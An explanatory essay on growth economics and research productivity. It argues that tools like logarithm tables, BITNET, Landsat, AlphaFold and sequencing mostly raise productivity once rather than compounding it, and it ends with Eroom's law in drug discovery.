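# Why new tools raise research productivity once without compounding

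## What is the difference between a one-off gain and a compounding one?

A research tool is any instrument, method or machine that lets people make more progress in a field with the same effort. Logarithm tables turned long multiplications into short additions, and computers later did the arithmetic themselves. Networks carried papers and data between laboratories in seconds, gene sequencers read DNA far faster than chemists could by hand, and design software let engineers try out a part before anyone built it. Each tool made researchers lastingly more productive, but none set off progress that kept speeding itself up. Economists who study long-run growth explain this by distinguishing gains that raise the level of technology from gains that raise the rate at which it improves. This distinction now matters for whether AI will be another such tool, because AI systems do part of the research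 that goes into building better AI systems.

A one-off gain is a lasting rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Suppose a carpenter makes four chairs a day and, with practice, gets about 2% faster every year. Then she buys a power saw and makes eight. Her productivity, measured in chairs per day of work, has doubled and stays doubled for as long as she keeps the saw, but the following year she again gets 2% faster. Research productivity is the same kind of ratio. It is the progress researchers make per unit of effort, whether effort is counted in people, hours or money. Economists call a one-off gain a level effect. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), the Stanford economist Charles Jones explained that in a level effect, growth rises for a time and falls back, while income stays permanently higher.

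Now suppose the carpenter uses her saw to build a better saw, then uses that one to build another. This is a self-reinforcing loop, in which a technology's output is an input to improving the same technology. Such a loop doesn't guarantee compounding. If the first home-made saw makes her 10% faster, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, she ends up about 21% faster than she was with the shop-bought saw, however many more she builds. If instead every saw makes her 10% faster than the one before, she is 2.6 times as fast after ten saws and nearly seven times as fast after twenty. These gains compound because each improvement speeds the next, so growth continues without ever more input from outside.

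### The idea production function

Research has a complication that chair-making lacks. The thousandth chair is no harder to make than the first, but a field's easy discoveries tend to come early. Economists capture this with an equation that they call the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology in whatever one is studying: the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of a maize field, the productivity of a whole economy. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises.
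- S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) stands for crowding. If twice as many people hunt for ideas, some of them will find the same ones. When λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of discovery; when λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%.
- δ (delta) is the quality of the researchers' tools. It multiplies everything else, so a tool that doubles δ doubles what the same people discover in a year.
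- β (beta) stands for rising difficulty. Past discoveries help researchers by giving them more to build on, and hinder them because the easy finds have gone. The exponent 1−β nets these effects against each other.

The role of β is easier to see in percentages. Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ S^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, the denominator grows as technology advances, so each further percentage point of growth takes more research than the last. If β is 3, a field that has doubled its technology needs eight times (2 cubed) as much effective research to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If β is zero, the denominator is always 1 and research never gets harder.

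Papers use different letters for the same function. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses α instead of δ. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use θ for δ and φ for 1−β, so φ = 1 means β = 0.

### Romer's permanent speed-up and Jones's higher level

Whether a better tool permanently speeds up progress depends almost entirely on β. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer observed that any number of people can use an idea at once, and that once someone has paid the cost of creating a set of instructions, others can reuse it at no additional cost. His model of research amounts to the function above with λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate is δ times S.

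Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, writes that the key assumption of Romer's growth model is that each discovery raises later researchers' productivity by just enough for a constant research effort to keep growth at a steady percentage rate forever. Under this assumption, a tool that doubles δ, the model's research productivity parameter, permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer similarly concluded that larger markets induce more research and so raise the growth rate as well as the level of income.

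The same equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers would double growth. In the twentieth century the number of researchers rose many times over while growth rates stayed roughly flat. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model because of this mismatch. In the modified version β is above zero.

What follows takes only a few steps. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n, so that S^λ grows at λn. Suppose also that technology has settled into steady growth at some rate g, so that A^β grows at βg. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction δ S^λ / A^β must grow equally fast. So λn equals βg, and

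g = λn / β

The tool term δ has dropped out, so long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, how much researchers crowd one another and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better tools raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The result also holds in richer models. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which adds physical capital and several other features, changes that raise the flow of research input shift the level of the economy and the path it takes to get there, but don't change long-run growth.

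In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others resisted this conclusion. They kept Romer's permanent effects by assuming that a larger population makes more kinds of product. The number of researchers per product then stays the same as population grows, and more research on each product raises growth permanently without the explosion that Romer's version predicts. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in step with population. If products multiply more slowly, growth rates explode again, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population alone. These models also need β to be zero or very close to it within each product line. In 1998 Jones thought that only estimates of the parameters could decide between the theories. By 2021, after he and three colleagues had found β above zero in chips, crops, medicine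 and individual firms, he thought the evidence counted against Young and Peretto's type of model.

Romer's case is also fragile. Trammell and Korinek show that a constant number of researchers produces steady growth only if β is exactly zero; growth fades towards zero if β is even slightly positive and accelerates without limit if it is even slightly negative.

### A doubled tool, worked through

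Suppose research effort in a field grows fast enough that λn is 6% a year, and β is 3, which is roughly the value *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives for the US economy as a whole. Technology in this field then grows at 6 divided by 3, or 2% a year.

A new tool doubles δ. Nothing else changes, and the number of researchers keeps rising as before. Because δ multiplies the whole right-hand side, growth jumps at once from 2% to 4%, then starts to fall. The table compares growth in this field, year by year, with growth in the kind of field Romer described, where β is zero and a fixed research staff produced the same 2% growth before the tool arrived.

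| Years since the tool arrived | Growth, β = 3 | Technology above its old path, β = 3 | Growth, β = 0 | Technology above its old path, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 3.0% | 10% | 4.0% | 15% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 15% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 23 | 2.3% | 20% | 4.0% | 58% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 25% | 4.0% | 172% |
| Long run | 2.0% | 26% | 4.0% | no limit |

For the first few years the two fields look much alike, and measuring only the tool's immediate effect would not distinguish them. After 50 years, the field with β at zero has 2.7 times the technology it would otherwise have had, and the gap is still widening. The other field has a quarter more technology than it would otherwise have had, and its gap has nearly stopped growing.

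Growth falls back even if the tool works as well in year 50 as on the day it arrived, because discoveries get harder as technology advances. Researchers with the new tool make discoveries faster, so technology moves ahead of its old path. At a β of 3, every 1% by which technology exceeds that path raises the research effort needed for the next percentage point of growth by about 3%. When technology is 26% above the old path, the next percentage point takes twice as much effort as it would have there, because 1.26 cubed is about 2. Since the tool also doubles what researchers get done, growth returns to 2%. In general, doubling δ raises the final level of technology by a factor of 2^(1/β).

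The researchers still need the tool. If they lost it after fifty years, growth would drop to about 1% and recover only slowly, as technology fell back towards its original path. With the tool, technology follows a path that is 26% higher and grows at 2% a year, so the field reaches every later milestone about eleven and a half years sooner, but this lead never gets longer.

Jones gives a formula for how fast such a boost fades. If growth starts at g₀ and its long-run rate is g, the time it takes to fall halfway back is

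ln((g₀ + g) / g₀) / (βg)

For the doubled tool this is the logarithm of 1.5 divided by 0.06, or 6.8 years. The answer is very sensitive to β. In Jones's illustration, growth starts at 2%, double its long-run rate of 1%, and the halfway point comes after 14 years when β is 3 and after 203 years when β is 0.2, the value he reports for computer chips. A lower β also makes the final gain far larger. Since 2^(1/0.2) is 32, a field like chip-making would end up with 32 times the technology from a single doubling of its tools, spread over several centuries. That is still a one-off gain, but over a thirty-year planning horizon it would be hard to distinguish from a compounding one, so the argument that tools give only level effects is weaker in such fields.

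### How a chain of one-off gains can pass for compounding

Most fields get more than one new tool. If tools keep improving so that δ grows at a steady rate, that rate is added to λn in the formula, and long-run growth becomes (λn + growth of δ) / β. In Trammell and Korinek's account of AI assistance in research, a single improvement puts the economy on a higher path at the old growth rate, while assistance that improves year after year also raises the growth rate. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a simulation study of automation, growth with β above zero likewise lasts only if the AI or the research effort keeps increasing.

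Suppose that in the worked example a tool that doubles δ arrives every 23 years instead of once. Growth then jumps with each new tool and declines until the next, ranging between about 4.7% and 2.3% and averaging 3%. If eight smaller tools replace each big one, spread evenly over the same period and each raising δ by about 9%, growth stays between 2.9% and 3.1%. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, technology then follows what looks like a straight line, the usual sign of exponential growth, even though each tool gives a one-off gain that is already fading when the next one arrives.

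Jones thinks a series of one-off gains produced what looked like compounding growth in the United States. Income per person grew at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years, which most economists took as a sign that the economy was on its long-run path. Jones pointed out in 2002 that this could not be quite right, because schooling and the share of workers in research had both been rising for decades, and neither can rise forever. Each increase raised growth temporarily, and the increases came regularly enough to hold growth constant at a rate higher than the economy could sustain. He estimated that these temporary sources accounted for more than 80% of growth from 1950 to 1993.

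His later estimate, which Jones published in 2021, splits up the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950:

- 0.7 percentage points from the rising share of people who do research
- 0.5 from longer schooling
- 0.3 from a better allocation of people and resources to the work that suits them, partly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined
- 0.2 from a larger share of the population in work
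- 0.3 from population growth

Only population growth can keep contributing indefinitely. Years of schooling are limited by lifespan, and the share of people working as researchers can't exceed 100%. If the other sources ran out and nothing replaced them, growth would settle at about 0.3% a year.

The exact shares are uncertain. Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, assumes the figure that divides the contribution of ideas between population and research share, and says the allocation estimate is very uncertain. But schooling and research shares clearly did rise, and both clearly have ceilings. They aren't tools in the way a gene sequencer is, but they enter the equation in the same way, since better-educated researchers have the same effect as a higher δ and a larger share of people in research raises S. Even the 2% starting rate in the worked example is partly a one-off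 gain, because no country's population grows at 6% a year, and research effort can rise that fast only while the share of people in research keeps growing.

A chain of this sort differs from a loop in where the next gain comes from. In a chain, it comes from outside the technology, as when another industry invents a new instrument, a government builds universities, or a generation of women enters the laboratory. If these outside gains stop, growth drifts back to λn / β within a couple of decades, or more slowly where β is low. In a loop, the advance in A itself raises δ or S, as when better chips run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. A loop can continue without outside gains if it is strong enough, but progress accelerates only if doubling research effort more than doubles whatever the research improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)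 applies this threshold to AI. Below it, a loop adds to the gain from a tool and then fades out, as the carpenter's did when each new saw brought half the improvement of the one before. Early figures may not distinguish these cases. The carpenter's first home-made saw made her 10% faster whether or not her gains were going to compound, and the difference appeared only with the second saw.

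## How much have research tools raised scientific output?

Economists have measured the effects of only a few research tools, nearly all of them from after 1980. They usually compare the change in output among researchers who got a tool with the change among similar researchers who didn't. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as more generous science funding. If a gap opens between the groups and then stops widening in percentage terms, that suggests the gain was one-off.

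In all these comparisons, a gap between the groups could mean that the tool helped people produce more, or only that output moved from one group to the other while the total stayed the same.

### Logarithm tables

Nobody made such a comparison for logarithm tables, which the Scottish mathematician John Napier introduced in 1614. Before then, an astronomer multiplying two seven-digit numbers had to work out 49 single-digit products and add them up. With a table, he looked up two logarithms, added them, and looked up the number whose logarithm was the sum. Johannes Kepler, who had spent years on the arithmetic of planetary orbits, soon adopted logarithms and built them into the *Rudolphine Tables* of planetary positions, which he published in 1627.

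About two centuries after John Napier published his logarithms in 1614, the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that they had cut months of calculation to days and so doubled the astronomer's life. He meant this as praise and had no measurements to support it. No one counted astronomers' results before and after 1614 or recorded how much time they spent on arithmetic, and once every astronomer had a table, there was no group without one for comparison. If Laplace was right, the gain was one-off. Later tables were longer and more accurate, but a multiplication still took three look-ups and an addition, so an astronomer in 1800 saved about as much time with logarithms as one in 1650.

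### University computer networks

Far better records exist for BITNET, a network that carried email and files between universities before the internet did. Yale and the City University of New York joined first, in May 1981. The other universities' joining dates are also known, so economists can compare universities that had joined with those that had not yet done so.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb 2006, final version 2008) covers 270 US universities and seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Once two universities were both on BITNET, they wrote papers together about 40% more often, after allowing for changes in each department's spending and numbers of doctorates and postdoctoral researchers. This increase was from a low base, as only about one pair in 750 published together in an average year. Joint papers did not increase before a pair connected. They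 began to rise the year after, rose steeply in the second and third years, and then stayed at the higher rate, which is consistent with a one-off gain.

Universities in the middle third of the research rankings gained most from BITNET. Their joint work with top-third universities more than doubled, with the largest increases between universities in the same city, and only the middle third published more papers overall. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work, so that a well-equipped laboratory could run an experiment and send the data elsewhere for analysis. They say they can't tell whether BITNET raised total productivity, because the seven journals they studied published no more papers over time, so an extra paper from one university largely displaced a paper from another. They also had no data on how much effort went into each paper.

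Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions over 25 years and counted their papers in all journals. BITNET, an early computer network linking universities, had no significant effect on the average scientist's number of papers, but scientists at universities ranked 26 to 50 published 17% more and women published 13% more. Scientists at the top 25 universities published no more papers than before, but their work appeared in journals with an impact factor (average citations per article) about 11% higher.

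A year later, the final version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, reported a positive average effect, this time from 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions. UMSL (2011), the university where two of the team worked, summarised the gains as 18% more papers at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to the highest, and 12% more for women relative to men. The average effect therefore depends on the sample, but less well-placed scientists gained most in both versions. Neither version establishes whether growth changed, because the team estimated one average effect of having the network and did not track how that effect changed from year to year.

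Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger found in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after their university joined BITNET, mostly in newly formed teams.

### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat is a series of US satellites that have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. From 1985 a private company sold the images for $4,400 each and forbade buyers to share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

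By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many good satellite images and others with few. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) compared research on the two groups by dividing the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and matching them to some 24,000 papers. After 1995, papers about well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to papers about poorly covered ones, and highly cited papers rose sixfold. These increases started from a low base, since the average block appeared in 0.15 papers a year. The chance that a block appeared in any paper at all rose by about half.

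Most of the growth came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from authors outside rich countries. Scientists who had never used Landsat before 1995 introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for earlier users. They also introduced 38% more new vocabulary per abstract.

It is harder to say whether total scientific output rose. The number of papers in earth and environmental science as a whole shows no break in 1995, but Landsat papers were too small a share to move that total much. Some authors may have only swapped one data source or study area for another. The number of Landsat papers was still climbing when the data end in 2005, so it is unclear whether it was rising to a new level or had begun a lasting period of faster growth.

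The later history looks like a series of one-off gains. Nagaraj and colleagues found further effects from changes in access in 1999 and 2001. In 2008 the US Geological Survey put the images online for free, which left no room for further price cuts. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* describes a substantial rise in downloads and a rapid expansion of scientific use after that change.

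### AlphaFold and structural biologists

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000, and in five decades laboratories had worked out the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins. DeepMind began posting predictions in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million by 2022. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calling this a billion years of PhD time done in one year, which works out to five years for each of 200 million structures.

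The effect on structural biologists, the scientists who determine these shapes, has been far smaller. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared them with life scientists in other fields and found no change in how many papers they published. Citations to their new projects rose by 10%, and they published 4% more in high-impact journals. Unlike with BITNET and Landsat, well-placed scientists gained most, because highly cited scientists were twice as likely as others to use AlphaFold successfully in their research.

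Structures are a more direct measure than papers. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits barely changed, even though AlphaFold had clearly made one step easier. Scientists who use X-rays usually start from the known shape of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their measurements. For proteins with no solved relative, just under half of projects completed this step successfully before July 2021, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards.

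The count of structures may have stayed flat partly because scientists used AlphaFold to attempt harder proteins, a gain the count doesn't measure. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold were based on poorer raw measurements, which usually means a more difficult protein. After they adjusted for this, the finished structures were as good as those from other papers.

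Studies that compare users with non-users give larger figures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the field's baseline, though they published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported this study, as Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* discloses, but the lab kept control of the methods and the report. The higher submission rate and Hill and Stein's flat total could both be right. More productive scientists may have taken up AlphaFold first, despite efforts to match users with non-users who had similar careers, or users may have gained partly at others' expense. Hill and Stein's total avoids both problems, but without a comparison group it can't show whether deposits would have fallen without AlphaFold.

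*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins by how confidently AlphaFold predicts their structures. Deposits for a protein with complete, confident predictions rose by 41% relative to one with none. All of the increase came from further work on proteins already in the archive, which rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. Scientists may have moved from poorly predicted proteins to well predicted ones, which would be consistent with the flat total. But Hill and Stein found almost no shift in the average prediction confidence of the proteins scientists chose, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

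Mohnen and Gans also disagree with Sun and colleagues about whether AlphaFold widened the field. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after 2021, which they count as a gain of 4.4 points by late 2024. That estimate holds only if the decline would otherwise have continued. Mohnen and Gans, who compare proteins within the same years, found fewer structures from new protein families where AlphaFold's predictions were good. The disagreement also matters for later tools, because today's experiments supply the training data for the next prediction system. If experiments cluster around known proteins, that system will learn less about other proteins.

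The effect is clearer outside structural biology. Hill and Stein found that other basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins that had one, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Early drug testing showed no such rise. The gap in basic research between the two groups of proteins was still widening in the last year of data, so it could reflect either a one-time rise that is not yet complete or faster growth.

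### AI across the sciences

The largest figures come from studies of AI use in general, which are also the hardest to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) searched 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

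The threefold gap in output between AI users and non-users doesn't show that AI triples output, because prolific scientists in well-funded laboratories may be the ones who take up new methods. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found a gap, but people who start out alike can later differ in funding, ambition and collaborators. AlphaFold reached a whole field at once, so Yu could compare entire fields, regardless of which scientists chose to use it, and found no effect on the number of papers. AlphaFold is only one tool, but the contrast suggests that much of the threefold gap comes from differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who don't.

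Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than other papers, measured by how widely a sample of papers spreads on a map that places similar texts close together. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in follow-on work. They used AI mostly on topics with plenty of existing data. Since AI papers are only 0.75% of the total, the ground covered by science as a whole has not shrunk by 4.63%. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI systems should help scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse old data, in a passage quoted in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

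Large language models, which write and edit text, brought a more sudden change. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. It compared scientists who began using a language model to draft papers with similar scientists who did not, before and after the switch. Adopters' output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Following the same people through the change makes this better evidence than a plain comparison of users and non-users. But the models have been in wide use only since late 2022, which is too short a time to tell whether they raised output once or made it grow faster, and the part of the work they sped up was writing papers.

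Aidan Toner-Rodgers's widely quoted 2024 paper on AI in materials research is not evidence either way. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported large gains, but MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### Why output grows faster while a tool spreads

In the earlier worked example, the quality of a field's tools doubled for every researcher on the same day. Real tools take years to spread, and this alone can make a one-off gain look like faster growth. Each user gains only once, but total output grows faster than before while new users keep adopting the tool. When nobody is left to adopt it, growth falls back to its earlier rate.

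The table uses BITNET's spread to illustrate the size of this effect. It covers the 270 universities in Agrawal and Goldfarb's data, on the simplifying assumption that any two of them raised their joint output by the full 40% as soon as both had joined.

| Year | Universities on BITNET | Pairs with both on BITNET | Joint papers above their old path | Growth this added per year since the previous row |
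|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 3 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1984 | 66 | 6% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 1987 | 183 | 46% | 18% | 5.0% |
| 1990 | 225 | 69% | 28% | 2.6% |
| Everyone connected | 270 | 100% | 40% | 0% from then on |

From 1984 to 1987, joint papers grew about 5% a year faster than before. No pair of universities gained more than once, though, and this extra growth had halved by 1990. Even if every remaining university had joined, the further gain would have been less than 10%.

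AlphaFold spread along the same kind of curve, only faster. By 2024, 20.5% of new structures came from papers that cite it. Sun and colleagues predicted the later levelling-off by fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the first 18 months of uptake. BITNET spread unevenly. According to Ding and colleagues, nearly all of the top 25 universities joined within five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had joined by 1990. Slow adopters make the period of faster growth longer and gentler, and so harder to recognise as temporary.

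Scientists who already use a tool can gain again when a better version comes out. Language models improve every few months, so a series of one-time gains could keep scientists' output rising for years after they have all started using the models.

### Do more papers mean more progress?

Most of these studies count papers, but the number of papers can grow without science progressing faster. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point out that the number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, while by several measures breakthroughs have not kept pace. They call this the production-progress paradox. If a shortage of papers had been holding science back, progress should have sped up long ago. They think much of the problem is that universities and funders reward quantity. AI makes papers easier to produce, so under the same rewards scientists will produce more of them,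 and the gap between production and progress will widen.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI could harm science, not just fail to help it, because some scientists use machine learning without the expertise it needs. Their literature survey found errors in more than 600 papers, and other researchers may build on those results. In *Could AI slow science?*, they add that individual scientists can benefit without science as a whole benefiting, because science rewards truth better than a market does but adapts less well to sudden changes in technology.

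Kusumegi and colleagues' results give the argument some support. Complex, polished writing used to go with better papers, so editors and reviewers could treat it as a rough sign of quality. Among papers drafted with a language model, more elaborate prose now tends to go with weaker work instead. Reviewers therefore have more papers to judge and can rely less on the writing to judge them.

A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, called the essay's introduction and framing misleading. The complaint has some basis. The essay opens with predictions that AI will cure cancer and fit a century of progress into a decade. Those predictions concern systems far more capable than those of 2025, but the essay's evidence is about tools that scientists already use. They could be right about those tools and still be wrong about AI that carries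 out research itself.

Rising difficulty could also explain the paradox. If discoveries get harder, the record would look much the same even if scientists had perfect incentives. A tool that produces more papers adds little if the extra papers are mostly padding, but a better tool still raises the level of technology if the extra effort is real and the problems have become harder. Both explanations probably apply, and we can't tell how much each contributes by counting papers.

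AlphaFold's record counts against the idea that AI must lead to overproduction. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, and their new projects received more citations. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on novelty and receive more citations in both the short and the long run, although the results depend heavily on how scientists use AI. Papers that adapt AI to a field's problems have especially high citation impact. But citations are imperfect evidence. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson caution that AI papers may attract them partly because AI is fashionable, and Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly object that scientists pursue citations for the same reasons they pursue publications.

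Blekhman takes a position between the two sides, as the "yet" in his title suggests. He compares AI in science with the earlier productivity paradox, when businesses bought computers for years before economists could find the benefit in productivity statistics. On this view, faster progress isn't expected early on, so its absence today doesn't show that AI will fail to bring it. But the same absence would also fit a tool that will never deliver much. A better test would measure progress directly rather than through papers. This is possible in fields with a physical measure, such as crop yield or the number of transistors on a chip.

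## Why did faster screening and sequencing not speed up drug discovery?

The output of drug research is easier to count than scientific progress in general, because regulators approve a known number of new medicines each year and companies report their research spending. Between 1950 and 2010, tools used in early drug research became tens or hundreds of times more productive, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times more productive. Over the same period, the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell about a hundredfold.

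### Faster chemistry, screening and sequencing

Drug development usually starts with a target, a protein in the body that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. Human trials follow. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in up to about 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in as many as 3,000.

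New tools sped up the early steps of drug discovery. Combinatorial chemistry lets chemists make many related molecules at once by joining a set of building blocks in different combinations. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year because of advances in this method during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of molecules against a target, cut the cost of testing tenfold from the mid-1990s.

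DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find targets by showing which genes differ in a disease, improved most of all. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which draws on figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, shows that the cost of reading a human genome fell about 190,000-fold, from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, it would have fallen about a thousandfold. In 2008 alone, the cost dropped from $3 million to $750,000 as laboratories switched to machines that read many DNA fragments in parallel.

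These figures cover the cost of producing the sequence but, according to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, not the cost of assembling the fragments, finding the variants or interpreting the results. Since 2008 they have also been based on assembly guided by an existing reference genome, which is easier than assembly without one. Sequencing became vastly cheaper, but the figures don't measure the cost of learning which variants cause a disease.

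### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and three colleagues compared these gains with the industry's output in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years, that is roughly a hundredfold fall. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore spelled backwards.

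*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell, reports that approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending climbed. A count of approvals is a crude measure, since it gives a marginal cancer drug the same weight as a vaccine that protects billions, and an approval in 1960 meant something different from one today. But financial returns, which give more weight to the drugs that sell, also fell after about 2000. Before then, rising profits had hidden the decline in approvals per dollar.

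### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues suggested four causes in 2012. Scannell thinks the most important is arguably the one they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Drug companies are in roughly the position songwriters would be in if everyone could have the Beatles' records for next to nothing and never tired of them. When a patent expires, a drug's price often falls to around 10% of the branded price, and the drug works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant, even if ideas for one are no harder to find.

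If competition from good, cheap old drugs were the only obstacle, research should have gone well wherever no such drug existed. But in advanced Alzheimer's disease, where patients have few alternatives, candidates keep failing. Competition from old drugs explains why companies left the diseases they were good at treating, but something else must explain why they did so poorly in the diseases they moved to.

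The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely ask for less later. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies from 1962 to prove that their drugs worked. Trials became slower and more expensive. Scannell also notes that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried out drugs on patients in ways that may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today. But productivity was already falling before 1962 and kept falling at much the same pace for decades, so the decline doesn't look like the effect of a few changes in the law.

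Past profits led companies to add people and projects without asking whether these paid off, which is called the "throw money at it" tendency. There is some evidence of crowding, the λ of the idea production function. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and companies had chosen them with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. But if waste were the main cause, financial pressure should have reduced it. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the forecast return on research at the largest companies at 10.1% in 2010 and 1.5% in 2019, yet the cost per drug rose over those years from $1.19 billion to nearly $2 billion.

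The last cause is the "basic research–brute force" bias, the belief that knowing more about molecules and testing more of them would greatly improve the odds of success in patients. *Managing risks in drug discovery*, a 2016 review, describes two checks on published research that give reason to doubt this. In one, only six of 53 landmark cancer studies held up when researchers tried to repeat them. In the other, a survey of 57 company projects, more than two thirds ran into major discrepancies with the published data. If a company screens a million molecules against the wrong target, it will find one that hits the target very well but is unlikely to help patients.

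### Why a better screen beats a bigger one

Scannell and Bosley expressed the brute-force argument mathematically. They judge a laboratory test by its predictive validity, the correlation ρ (rho) between drug candidates' scores on the test and their performance in people. When ρ is 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as they would rank in patients, and when ρ is 0, it is no better than choosing at random.

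Suppose both scores follow a bell curve and we measure them in standard deviations above the average candidate. Then, on average,

performance in patients = ρ × score on the screen

A company that screens 1,000 candidates can expect the best one to score about 3.24. If ρ is 0.5, that candidate can be expected to be only 1.62 above the average candidate in patients, because half of its lead on the screen came from things that don't matter in people. Screening 100,000 candidates raises the best score to 4.39 and the expected performance in patients to 2.20. The company could have got the same improvement by screening 1,000 candidates with a test whose ρ was about 0.68.

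| Candidates screened | Best score on the screen | Expected performance in patients, ρ = 0.5 | ρ at which 1,000 candidates would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.75 |

Each tenfold increase in throughput helps less than the one before, and each helps less than raising ρ by 0.1. Scannell and Bosley reached a similar result using a different measure, the share of chosen candidates that go on to succeed. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ mattered more than a tenfold change in throughput. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, if they could measure it at all, whereas a tenfold increase in a machine's speed is easy to notice.

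Using several mediocre tests in a row is less efficient than using one good test. In one calculation, where the top tenth of candidates are good enough, a single test with a ρ of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row at 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three at 0.6 need 70. A second test can even make selection worse if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with results in patients. Researchers therefore can't validate one laboratory model just by showing that it matches another.

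### Why good tests run out

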